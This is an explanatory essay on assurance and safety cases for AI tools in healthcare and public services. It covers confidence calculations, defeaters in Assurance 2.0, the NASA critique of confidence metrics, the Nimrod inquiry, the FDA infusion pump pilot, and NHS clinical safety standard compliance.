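In safety engineering, whoever creates a risk usually has to justify it. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) likewise says that any technology "has to prove its worth". The developer gains from the sale, holds most of the evidence and can choose to wait, while the patient or claimant usually has none of these advantages.

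The best objection to requiring evidence for a new tool is that nobody required it for the old process. If night staff with a long queue miss one bleed in ten, a rule that examines only the new tool helps keep a dangerous process in use. This is a good reason to measure the old process by the same standard and report both results, but not to assume that the new tool is better, because it could be even worse.

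The burden of proof can also shift as evidence comes in. Before the MASAI trial, a screening programme did not have to justify keeping two readers for every mammogram. A programme with equipment and staff similar to the trial's should now be able to explain why it still does. When a benefits agency wants to switch on a fraud model, the burden is on the agency, because it chose the model and holds the records. Until it has checked a random sample of the flags, it has no evidence that the flagged families did anything wrong.

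## How confident a reviewer should be

If a hospital claims that a scan-ranking tool misses no more than 1% of bleeds, it is making a claim about risk. A reviewer also has to judge how likely the claim is to be true, which is a matter of confidence. A reviewer can be almost certain that one tool misses 10% of bleeds but have little idea whether another misses 1%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day, and past records show that such predictions come true 95% of the time. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster and isn't part of the forecast.

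### Two calculations

Suppose a developer claims that a system fails in at most 1 case in 10,000, and a reviewer is 99% confident that this is true. If the reviewer knows nothing about how the system behaves when the claim is false, it might then fail every time. The chance of failure on the next case could be as high as:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

That is about 1%, or a hundred times the figure in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the reviewer's doubt, so a stricter claim of 1 in a million would hardly change the result. It would help much more to know how often the system fails if the developer is wrong. If separate evidence showed that it fails in at most 1 case in 100 even then, the total would drop to about 2 in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest a similar fallback in *Assurance 2.0*: a reviewer who is only 90% confident of a demanding claim may be 99% confident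 of a weaker one, which may be enough.

Confidence in a design can also replace some testing. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) calculates the chance of failure by multiplying the chance that a system contains a fault by the chance that a faulty system fails in use. Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed a fault and asked for tests showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the software had no faults, tests showing a rate below 1 in 100 would have been enough. Developers of learned models can rarely reduce testing this way because these models are expected to make some errors, such as a scan tool missing a bleed.

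The second calculation concerns long arguments. If a case depends on ten independent sub-claims and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues met this problem in a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, where each of seven components needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. They thought developers would find this very hard to achieve, especially for claims about future events.

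The figure of 60% depends on the doubts being independent. If all ten sub-claims rest on the same data set, they may be all true or all false, and confidence in all ten could be as high as 95%. If no two of them could be false together, it would be 50%. The figure measures confidence in the argument, and a tool can be safe even if one sub-claim in its case is false. A low figure is therefore a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the tool is dangerous.

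### Ways to judge confidence

A confidence argument doesn't need numbers. The author marks a link in the main argument and writes a second argument for why readers should trust that link. For the scan tool, the author would cite the test on past scans in the main argument. In the confidence argument, the author would explain that the radiologists who marked the bleeds were qualified and worked independently, and that the hospital tested the version it plans to use. Readers who only want to know why the tool is safe can skip the confidence argument.

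A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain statements, with probabilities for how each depends on others. Software then calculates how evidence about one statement changes confidence in the rest. The network is useful when items of evidence overlap, such as two tests that used the same scans. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and experts disagree widely about them. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated the failure rate of the same system, discussed it and revised their estimates. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine experts' estimates still differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

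*Belief functions*, from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory, let a reviewer leave some belief uncommitted. *Subjective logic* is a related method that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the usual formulas for r observations in favour of a claim and s against it:

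- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

A reviewer with no observations has an uncertainty of 1. A reviewer with 49 observations for a claim and 49 against it has 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty. Both might put the probability at 50%, but only the first has a strong reason to ask for more evidence.

Rushby's own standard is *indefeasibility*, which means the reviewer must have considered everything so thoroughly that no new information would change the decision. He explains it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would abandon that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. A safety case can also reach the right conclusion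 by luck.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows some doubts to remain under this standard if reviewers have identified them and are confident that they would not change the decision. It also says that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and it leaves AI to other papers. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so a strict reviewer might have to reject every assurance case for one. Hospitals can still use the standard by asking what they might learn next month that would make them switch an AI tool off, and then trying to find it out now.

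### The NASA study of confidence figures

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) checked whether methods for calculating confidence give sensible answers. They collected twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or close relatives, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each paper's worked example and succeeded for ten methods. They then altered the examples, keeping the original weights and rules where possible so that nobody could blame the results on odd settings.

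They found implausible results for nine of the twelve papers. The other three contained no example they could use in this way. The first two rows of the table come from one method based on belief functions, and the third comes from a Bayesian network.

| Change to the example | Sensible effect on confidence in safety | Calculated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence about 1 of 21 hazards turns out to be bad | A large fall | 0.801 to 0.765 |
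| Someone lists 19 of those hazards as a single hazard, with the same system and evidence | None | 0.765 to 0.079 |
| Confidence that the hazard list is complete goes from 99.9% to 0.1% | A collapse | 90.0% to 86.4% |

With six of the methods, good evidence in one place could mask missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. This is a serious fault in a safety calculation because a single uncontrolled hazard can kill someone. For example, a hospital could get a reassuring total with excellent evidence on twenty hazards but no evidence that anybody reads unflagged scans at night.

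Other faults were specific to one method. Under one set of questions, a hazard log produced by two incompetent engineers could score very highly if they had worked independently and someone had recorded their incompetence, because the question about competence was only whether there was "information on the competency of the personnel". Another method treated two systems as identical although one carried at least 100,000 times the risk of the other. It considered how often failures happened separately from how bad they were, so it did not show which failures were the bad ones.

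The published evidence for the methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments, but the researchers used the same data to set up the method and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but nobody had measured whether it did.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use these methods to decide whether to release a critical system until there is better evidence that they work. Their counterexamples prove that the methods can go wrong but not how often, and they accept that a method with odd failures might still be right most of the time. They want the methods' supporters to show that different people get similar figures for the same argument, that different good arguments for one system get similar figures, and that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.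 The first test alone is not enough, because a method that always gives "medium" would pass it.

### Replies to the study

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves used to multiply confidence figures together or add up the doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use, because the figure for the top claim always comes out very low and hardly depends on the argument. In their new method, they first work out why a claim has several sub-claims. The sub-claims may all be necessary, as in the example with ten, or they may be different ways of establishing the same thing, in which case confidence should rise. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and either would be enough, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

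They also check the logic of an argument and look for objections before they calculate anything. They say the NASA counterexamples don't apply to the new method. This answers those examples well, but it isn't evidence that systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

They defend numbers in general by arguing that words can mislead too, as when American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. But they also give an example against numbers. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

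Herd and colleagues try to make confidence figures *compositional*, meaning that a reviewer can calculate the figure for a whole argument from its parts. They assign an opinion in subjective logic to every claim and item of evidence, and a rule for combining opinions to every link. One rule applies when all the sub-claims are necessary, another when any one is enough, and a third when several sources support the same claim. Each link also has its own strength, so a reviewer can trust a test result but doubt that it supports the claim.

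In their example, three items of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which give the top claim 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Even with complete belief in all three items, belief in the top claim would reach only 0.86, because some confidence is lost at each link. A reviewer can use the calculation to see where.

One sub-claim in the example has no evidence, but this doesn't lower the result because the rule treats that sub-claim as extra support for something another sub-claim already supports. That is reasonable if it really is only extra support. If the author chose that rule for two sub-claims that were both necessary, the total would hide a gap, much as in the NASA study. The rules also assume that the evidence is independent, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue, for instance when several measures come from one data set. They assume the strengths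 of the links, as the paper isn't about how to obtain them.

Few engineers use such calculations. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people from their professional networks who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, and 12 had looked for defeaters. Only two had calculated confidence for a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of doing so. Several didn't know what to do with a result such as 0.82. One asked whom to trust if two people put in "totally different numbers".

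The numbers are more useful for exploring an argument than for deciding whether to accept it. A reviewer can halve the confidence in each sub-claim in turn to see which change affects overall confidence most, which is informative even if the starting figures are rough. A rule letting hospitals switch on any tool that scores above 0.9 would need the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

### Assurance 2.0

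Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to make assurance cases more rigorous. They want each step to be deductive and people to attack the case while they are still writing it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) justify this on the grounds that human judgement is fallible and people tend to favour what they already believe.

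The attack is mainly a search for defeaters. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a list of bleeds that the tool missed. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as a test run on the wrong version of the software. The author has to either show that the defeater is mistaken or change the system or the case. The defeater and the answer both stay on record for later reviewers.

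A second team can also write a *counter-case*, which argues that the top claim is false. This team's job is easier because one strong defeater is enough. Doubts that nobody can remove are called *residual doubts*, and somebody has to assess the risk from each and decide whether to accept it.

There is some evidence that deliberately searching for doubts finds real problems. One engineer told Diemert and colleagues that the first such search in a series of safety cases turned up about 25 problems that earlier cases for the same product had missed, and that about a dozen were hard to fix. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. These are individual success stories, so they don't show how often a search finds nothing or how much it misses.

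It is also hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, but the people who judge this may be tired of looking. Some researchers instead count answered defeaters and report "3 of 4" as a measure of confidence. An author can inflate this score by adding 96 trivial defeaters and answering them all, then reporting 99 of 100 with the serious one still open. Researchers also disagree about whether answering a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to what it was before. The second view seems right when the objection was mistaken, although a hard search that finds little should raise confidence somewhat.

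### A defeater for the scan tool

One claim is that the hospital's tool flags at least 95% of scans that show a bleed. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 past scans in its test showed bleeds and the tool flagged 96 of those 100.

Assurance 2.0 asks how well this result separates a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *confirmation measures* for this, including one by the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. If T is the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and F is the chance of seeing it when the claim is false, the measure is:

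(T − F) ÷ (T + F)

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and negative for evidence against the claim. Here the evidence is that the tool flagged at least 95 of the 100 bleeds. The probability of that result depends on how well the tool really detects bleeds.

| Share of all bleeds the tool would flag | Chance that it flags at least 95 of 100 |
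|---|---|
| 98% | 98% |
| 94% | 44% |
| 90% | 6% |

For comparing a tool that finds 98% of bleeds with one that finds 90%, the measure is (0.98 − 0.06) ÷ (0.98 + 0.06), or about 0.88, so the test is strong evidence. For comparing 98% with 94%, it is only 0.38. The hospital can be fairly sure that it hasn't bought a bad tool, but a tool that falls just short of the claim would pass nearly half the time. A test with more bleeds would better distinguish a 98% tool from a 94% one.

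Now a reviewer raises a defeater. The hospital had given the developer past scans to train the tool, and some of them may be in the test. A bad tool can do well on scans it was trained on, so F could be almost as high as T, and the measure would fall to nearly zero. This defeater is undercutting, because the tool may still be good but the test no longer shows it.

The hospital could compare the developer's list of training scans with its own test set. If they overlap, or the developer has no list, it can test the tool on new scans, taken after the developer finished training that version. Suppose the tool flags 97 of another 100 bleeds in these scans. That resolves the defeater, so the author replaces the old test with the new one and adds a sub-claim that no test scan was used in training, with the dates as evidence.

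A team writing the counter-case might then ask about bleeds that the radiologists missed when they marked the scans. If there were three and the tool missed them too, it would have found 97 of 103, or 94%, and the claim would no longer match the result. The hospital can look for patients whose bleeds were found in the following weeks, but it won't trace everyone, because some will have gone to other hospitals. A named doctor should decide whether to accept the remaining doubt or lower the claim to, say, 90%.

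### What a number adds for ethical claims

More scans would reduce doubt about the scan tool, because that doubt is about facts. Doubt about an ethical claim is often different. In the case for Dora, the automated telephone assistant, the open question was whether its limits on clinicians' choices were "undue". Suppose three reviewers are 90% confident that the limits are acceptable and three are 10% confident. The average of 50% could be mistaken for a lack of evidence, when all six may agree about every fact and disagree about how much say clinicians ought to have.

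The author can split the claim into a factual part and a value judgement. Reviewers can reasonably be 95% confident of the factual part, that clinicians can refuse to use Dora for a particular patient. Whether a right to refuse is enough is the value judgement, and a reader learns more about it from the reasons on each side, and from who has the authority to decide, than from a percentage.

Deductive steps don't remove this kind of doubt. An agency could define a fair fraud model as one whose false-positive rates differ by no more than two percentage points between groups. A reviewer could be 99% sure the model meets this definition and still think the definition is wrong. The calculated confidence in "the model is fair" would be very high only because the calculation left out the doubt about the definition.

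Some numbers do help with disagreements about values. For the hospital group's triage tool, the benefits outweighed the harms unless an extra missed case in the minority group counted more than three and a half times as much as one prevented in the majority group. People can then see that they need to settle only whether the ratio should be above that threshold. If nobody thinks it should be above two, the hospitals can go ahead as far as that test is concerned, even though people haven't agreed on a ratio.

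Rushby's standard is also harder to meet for ethical claims. An author who hasn't asked clinicians about Dora can't say that no new information would change the decision, no matter how carefully the engineers have searched for defeaters.

### AI tools that write or review cases

Searching for defeaters takes time, and language models can list many in seconds. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a talk to software certification specialists, covered practical experience of using the models this way. The job suits them fairly well because a person can check each suggestion, and a bad one takes only a few minutes to reject. The danger is that the list will be incomplete. AI reviewers of clinical notes are poor at noticing omissions, and they may miss gaps in an argument for the same reason.

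A good test of such a tool would use cases with faults that people have since discovered. For example, testers could give it the wildfire detector's case as it stood before anyone knew that the model failed in cities. They would count the real faults it found and the worthless objections it raised, and compare both counts with those of human reviewers who had a day to read the same documents.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues used language models to estimate the probabilities that go into a confidence calculation. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. Language models played all the experts. The researchers say this is easier to reproduce than a human panel, could be more transparent and deserves further study. But reproducible estimates can be wrong every time, like those from the method that always answers "medium". Copies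 of one model are also likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different training.

In their 2026 study of the fictional robot maker, Barrett and colleagues point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, but an AI can now write a coherent case that nobody in the organisation understands. They propose that the decision-maker should write a short assurance case about their own understanding, showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it. The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers have devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

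A hospital could try a simple version before it approves the scan tool. It could ask the doctor who signs the case to say, without looking at the document, which claims would lose their support if the hospital bought a new scanner.

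## Whether assurance cases make systems safer in practice

Safety cases take time and money that organisations could spend on other safety work, so it matters whether they prevent harm. Industries have written them for more than half a century, but there is little direct evidence of whether they do. Most of it comes from accident inquiries, the opinions of people who write or review cases, and surveys of whether organisations have written them.

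### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case, completed in March 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, strongly criticised the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, although there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

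*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how the Nimrod safety case was written and approved. The original manufacturers wrote the whole case. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, were still open or poorly controlled.

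Both sides of the debate cite the loss of the Nimrod aircraft. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that it would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. On that view, the method was sound but people applied it badly. A critic can answer that a method is weak if experienced companies can spend four years on it and still miss the danger of fuel next to a hot pipe. One accident can't settle the debate, because nobody knows how many accidents other safety cases have prevented.

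Haddon-Cave found similar complaints in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which heard that operators relied on consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". Haddon-Cave also listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. For example, authors gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed, not as they had become. A hospital would repeat the second mistake if its case for an AI scribe still described the version it first bought.

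Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

### Leveson's argument and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Somebody who sets out to show that a system is safe can usually find something to cite. If people can write a convincing case for a dangerous system almost as easily as for a safe one, a convincing case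 is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says research has shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case untainted by this bias. Hawkins takes this criticism seriously, as well as Leveson's complaints that people often start writing the case after the design is finished and treat it as paperwork. His remedy is to stop after each layer of claims and look for challenges. Another remedy is to write counter-cases. Both are sensible, but nobody has shown that either reduces accidents.

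Leveson also thinks that writing arguments can take the place of safety work. In testimony published as MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she described a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe. She contrasted this with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Before 1963 the navy lost a submarine every two or three years, and Leveson said it had lost none since the programme began. It did lose the *Scorpion* in 1968, but had not certified it under the programme.

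The main reply came from Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped to develop Britain's offshore safety regime. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper, he objected most to her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". She gave no source for it, and he said that North Sea data did not support it. But the figures he cited start in the late 1990s, several years after offshore safety cases became compulsory, so they can't show whether accidents fell when the cases were introduced.

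Wilkinson also thought submarines were a poor comparison with offshore installations. One organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, so it can write detailed rules for them. Many companies run offshore installations, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. AI in hospitals is more like the oil industry in this respect, although a health service could write common rules for a product that many hospitals buy.

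Wilkinson cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra as evidence that safety cases help. The review found good support for the view that safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Because Vectra reviewed *perceived* benefits, its findings are better evidence that people found safety cases useful than that safety cases reduced injuries.

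Even regulators with access to the records have struggled to measure an effect. In 1996 Britain began requiring independent checks of the most safety-critical parts of offshore installations. In a study published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), evaluators tried to compare the results with what would have happened under the old certification system. They had too little cost data for a proper comparison and couldn't separate the effect of the checks from that of everything else that had changed.

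In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped develop the method, describe the evidence for its value as weak. Reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes", and the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on what interviewees said about their own work. They point out that most other safety methods also lack strong evidence. They think the useful question is whether a safety case prevents more harm than spending the same money on something else, such as detailed standards for one industry.

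### The infusion pump pilot

The FDA came closer to testing whether assurance cases make devices safer when, in 2010, it began asking manufacturers to include a safety assurance case in applications to sell new infusion pumps. These pumps deliver fluids and drugs in controlled doses, and faults in them can give a patient too much or too little. Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that an FDA branch chief found the first cases inadequate. Preparing them also slowed applications, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

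The FDA's pilot programme covered 30 applications submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. The agency's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports four results, each with more than one possible explanation.

| Result | Encouraging explanation | Discouraging explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA cleared more pumps | Companies had fixed more faults | A well-organised argument made weak evidence more persuasive |
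| Companies withdrew fewer applications | They prepared better | Some companies put off applying |
| Companies took longer to answer the FDA's questions | They were correcting real problems | They were rewriting documents |
| The FDA's review time did not change significantly | Reviewers could follow a longer submission easily | Reviewers looked no harder than before |

In its summary, the FDA doesn't report how large the changes were. With 30 applications, even a big change could be due to chance. For example, if the FDA had cleared 18 of 30 earlier applications and 24 of the 30 in the pilot, the difference would not be statistically significant.

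More importantly, all four results concern the approval process, and none shows whether fewer patients received the wrong dose. A rise in clearances could go with either more injuries or fewer, depending on whether the cleared pumps are safe. The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2014, recommends assurance cases but doesn't require them. It is meant to reduce recalls and "adverse events", which include injuries, but the pilot measured neither.

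A later fall in injuries would not have shown that assurance cases made pumps safer either. During the same period, the FDA wrote to manufacturers about design faults, held a public workshop, offered to examine software before companies applied, and began inspecting all 20 registered pump manufacturers. The FDA says inspection results have since improved, but any of these measures could be the reason. Researchers would need to compare injuries per million infusions between pumps with and without an assurance case, while the other rules stayed the same.

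### The NHS standards

England is a larger example, because NHS rules have called for safety cases for digital products since 2009. Under the standard DCB0129, the maker has to identify the clinical risks in its product, reduce them, and keep the safety case up to date as the product changes. A second standard, DCB0160, requires the organisation that uses the product to do the same for the product as used with its own staff, patients and other software.

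Suppose 50 hospital trusts buy the same AI scribe. The maker needs one safety case under DCB0129, and the trusts need 50 under DCB0160.

A *clinical safety officer*, a clinician trained in digital risk, has to oversee each case and may have to tell senior managers that a product isn't ready. The training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it online (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*), which is very little preparation for judging a learned model.

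NHS bodies must "have regard to" DCB0129 and DCB0160, which means taking the standards into account and having a good reason for departing from them. This is a weaker duty than the common description of the standards as mandatory suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that Parliament has since strengthened the law on information standards. The wording has been "must comply" since July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers as well. The current versions of the two standards still carry the old duty, but NHS England expects future versions to use the new powers.

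### How many products have a safety case

No central body checks whether these cases exist. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (the regional bodies that plan and fund care) in England. They received 204 replies, 178 of which had usable numbers, covering 14,747 deployments. A product used at ten trusts counts as ten deployments.

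| Documented safety case | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's and user's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Maker's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| User's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different organisations answered different questions. In the median organisation, about a quarter of deployments had both cases. The overall share is lower because organisations with many products tended to have cases for a smaller share of them.

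Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance. They counted 5,982, and the larger figure assumes that deployments without data were assured as often as the rest. That may be too optimistic, since organisations that can't find their records probably haven't written many safety cases. The total is also uncertain because trusts differed in what they counted as a product. Some reported 3 products and others more than 1,000, and one counted only its five main patient record systems.

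The survey covered all kinds of digital products, so it doesn't show how many AI tools lack a case. But the same problem has arisen with AI scribes. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) report in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that many clinicians turned out not to know their legal obligations when NHS England wrote to the service about scribes.

Two of the researchers declare that they sell clinical safety services, and they would benefit if hospitals bought more of these services. However, the figures came from the NHS organisations themselves, and other evidence is consistent with them. National Health Executive reports that England's health safety investigators found inconsistent compliance for electronic prescribing systems.

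A product without a safety case isn't necessarily dangerous. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that old systems with years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for years. For example, a coding error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates patients' risk of heart disease, went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 and affected more than 260,000 people. This is a good reason not to rely on a history of apparently trouble-free use, but it doesn't show that a safety case would have revealed the error sooner.

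Having a case also doesn't mean that a product is safe. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the cases, and they know of some that were barely altered templates or copies of another hospital's. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the 17% of deployments with both cases harm fewer patients than the 70% with neither. The study does show that a legal duty without monitoring has not been enough to get most of the cases written.

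### Why so few hospitals comply

In August 2026 the same research team published *Unfit for the future?*, an analysis of the reasons, in *BMJ Innovations*. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, summarises it. The paper's totals are slightly higher than those in the first, at 211 responding organisations and 14,848 technologies, but the shares are about the same.

The organisations had an average of one full-time clinical safety officer each, or 1.3 in hospital and other provider trusts. In the earlier survey, provider trusts used an average of 107 products, or about 80 for each full-time officer. An officer who works 220 days a year would have less than three days a year for each product, including all its updates. The actual time is probably shorter, because respondents said that officers usually had other duties. In 11 organisations the officer was a senior leader such as the chief nurse,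 who has the authority to stop a launch but hardly any time to read the safety case.

The researchers identified four causes from the comments that organisations sent with their figures: staff misunderstood the standards, organisations kept poor records and oversaw the work badly, the checks didn't work well, and managers treated the safety officer's role as an extra task. According to comments in the first paper, one organisation left it to suppliers to send their safety cases and did not record whether they had, and another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when somebody changed them. In a white paper published by Digital Health (2025), the safety officers' council also blames a lack of funding and pressure to finish quickly, which can lead to a "tick-box" approach.

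These explanations come from short written comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have learned more from interviews. Full compliance is possible, since 13 organisations in the first study reported it. But 8 of those were integrated care boards, which use few products, and the largest fully compliant trust had 50 products.

NHS England consulted on revising the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and gave AI as one reason for the review. Participants in 11 earlier focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products, better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the rules. NHS England has promised to report on the responses and propose an approach to the revision. A stronger duty could get more cases written, but if hospitals have no more staff time, many of them may be copied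 templates.

### What a case needs around it

Accident inquiries and surveys suggest several conditions that make a safety case more likely to improve safety. Nobody has tested these conditions in an experiment, but the reasons for them are fairly strong.

A case needs a reviewer who did not write it and has no stake in approving it. Wilkinson argues that a good regulator will counter confirmation bias by challenging the author. Leveson has suggested that regulators may instead adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, objected to Leveson's suggestion in *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange among safety specialists on the System Safety Mailing List. He asked why the engineers who help to certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. But those engineers work largely from shared guidelines, so their good record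 doesn't show how well a reviewer would resist a persuasive argument written for one product. A hospital could reduce the risk of bias by having the reviewer list the hazards before reading the author's case.

Appointing an independent reviewer doesn't guarantee a proper check. The inquiry found that QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave's wish for in-house authors is compatible with outside review, because the nurses and doctors who use a scribe know best how it can go wrong on their ward, but somebody from another trust would find it easier to say that the evidence is poor.

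The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. If officials can accept a case with 40% of its risks unresolved, the organisation submitting it has little reason to resolve them. British offshore operators need a regulator's permission, and the FDA can decline to clear a pump, but an NHS trust mostly decides for itself whether to go ahead. The 2026 analysis proposes giving enforcement to the Care Quality Commission, which already inspects hospitals. Such enforcement matters for AI scribes that only draft notes, because medical device rules no longer cover some of them, and the National Commission's staged authorisation presumably wouldn't either.

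A regulator's legal powers are of little use without enough inspectors. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some experts urged the United States to adopt British-style safety cases. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) argued against this, partly because the American regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. They could not have reviewed a case of several hundred pages for each one. A hospital regulator that had to read a separate case for every deployment would have the same problem, so it would need to concentrate on the riskiest products and check a random sample of the rest.

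Steinzor's other main objection was secrecy. Only the company and its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative could see a complete British offshore case. Steinzor wanted compliance documents open to public-interest groups, insurers and investors, because these groups could hold companies to account. Publication would also help researchers, since Habli and colleagues list the shortage of public examples as an obstacle to studying safety cases.

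Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of makers' assurance cases, preferably public, and a way for trusts to share their own. If 50 trusts used the same AI scribe and one discovered that it confused two drug names, the other 49 could check for the same fault. Companies will object that a full case can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. People writing a case may also admit fewer doubts if they expect journalists to read it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the claims, test results, known faults and unresolved doubts, and let the regulator see everything else.

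Publishing an assurance case doesn't guarantee that the people at risk will see it or be able to influence it. The Nimrod crews had the strongest interest in the aircraft's safety and knew how people really flew and maintained it, yet few had heard of its safety case. Executives told Lord Cullen's rail inquiry that they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions had been. Patients and benefit claimants are even further removed from whoever writes the case. In the 2025 survey, 36 organisations initially claimed an exemption from answering, and 13 of them gave some figures only after the researchers challenged the refusal. A patient is unlikely to go to that trouble to find out whether anyone has checked a scribe.

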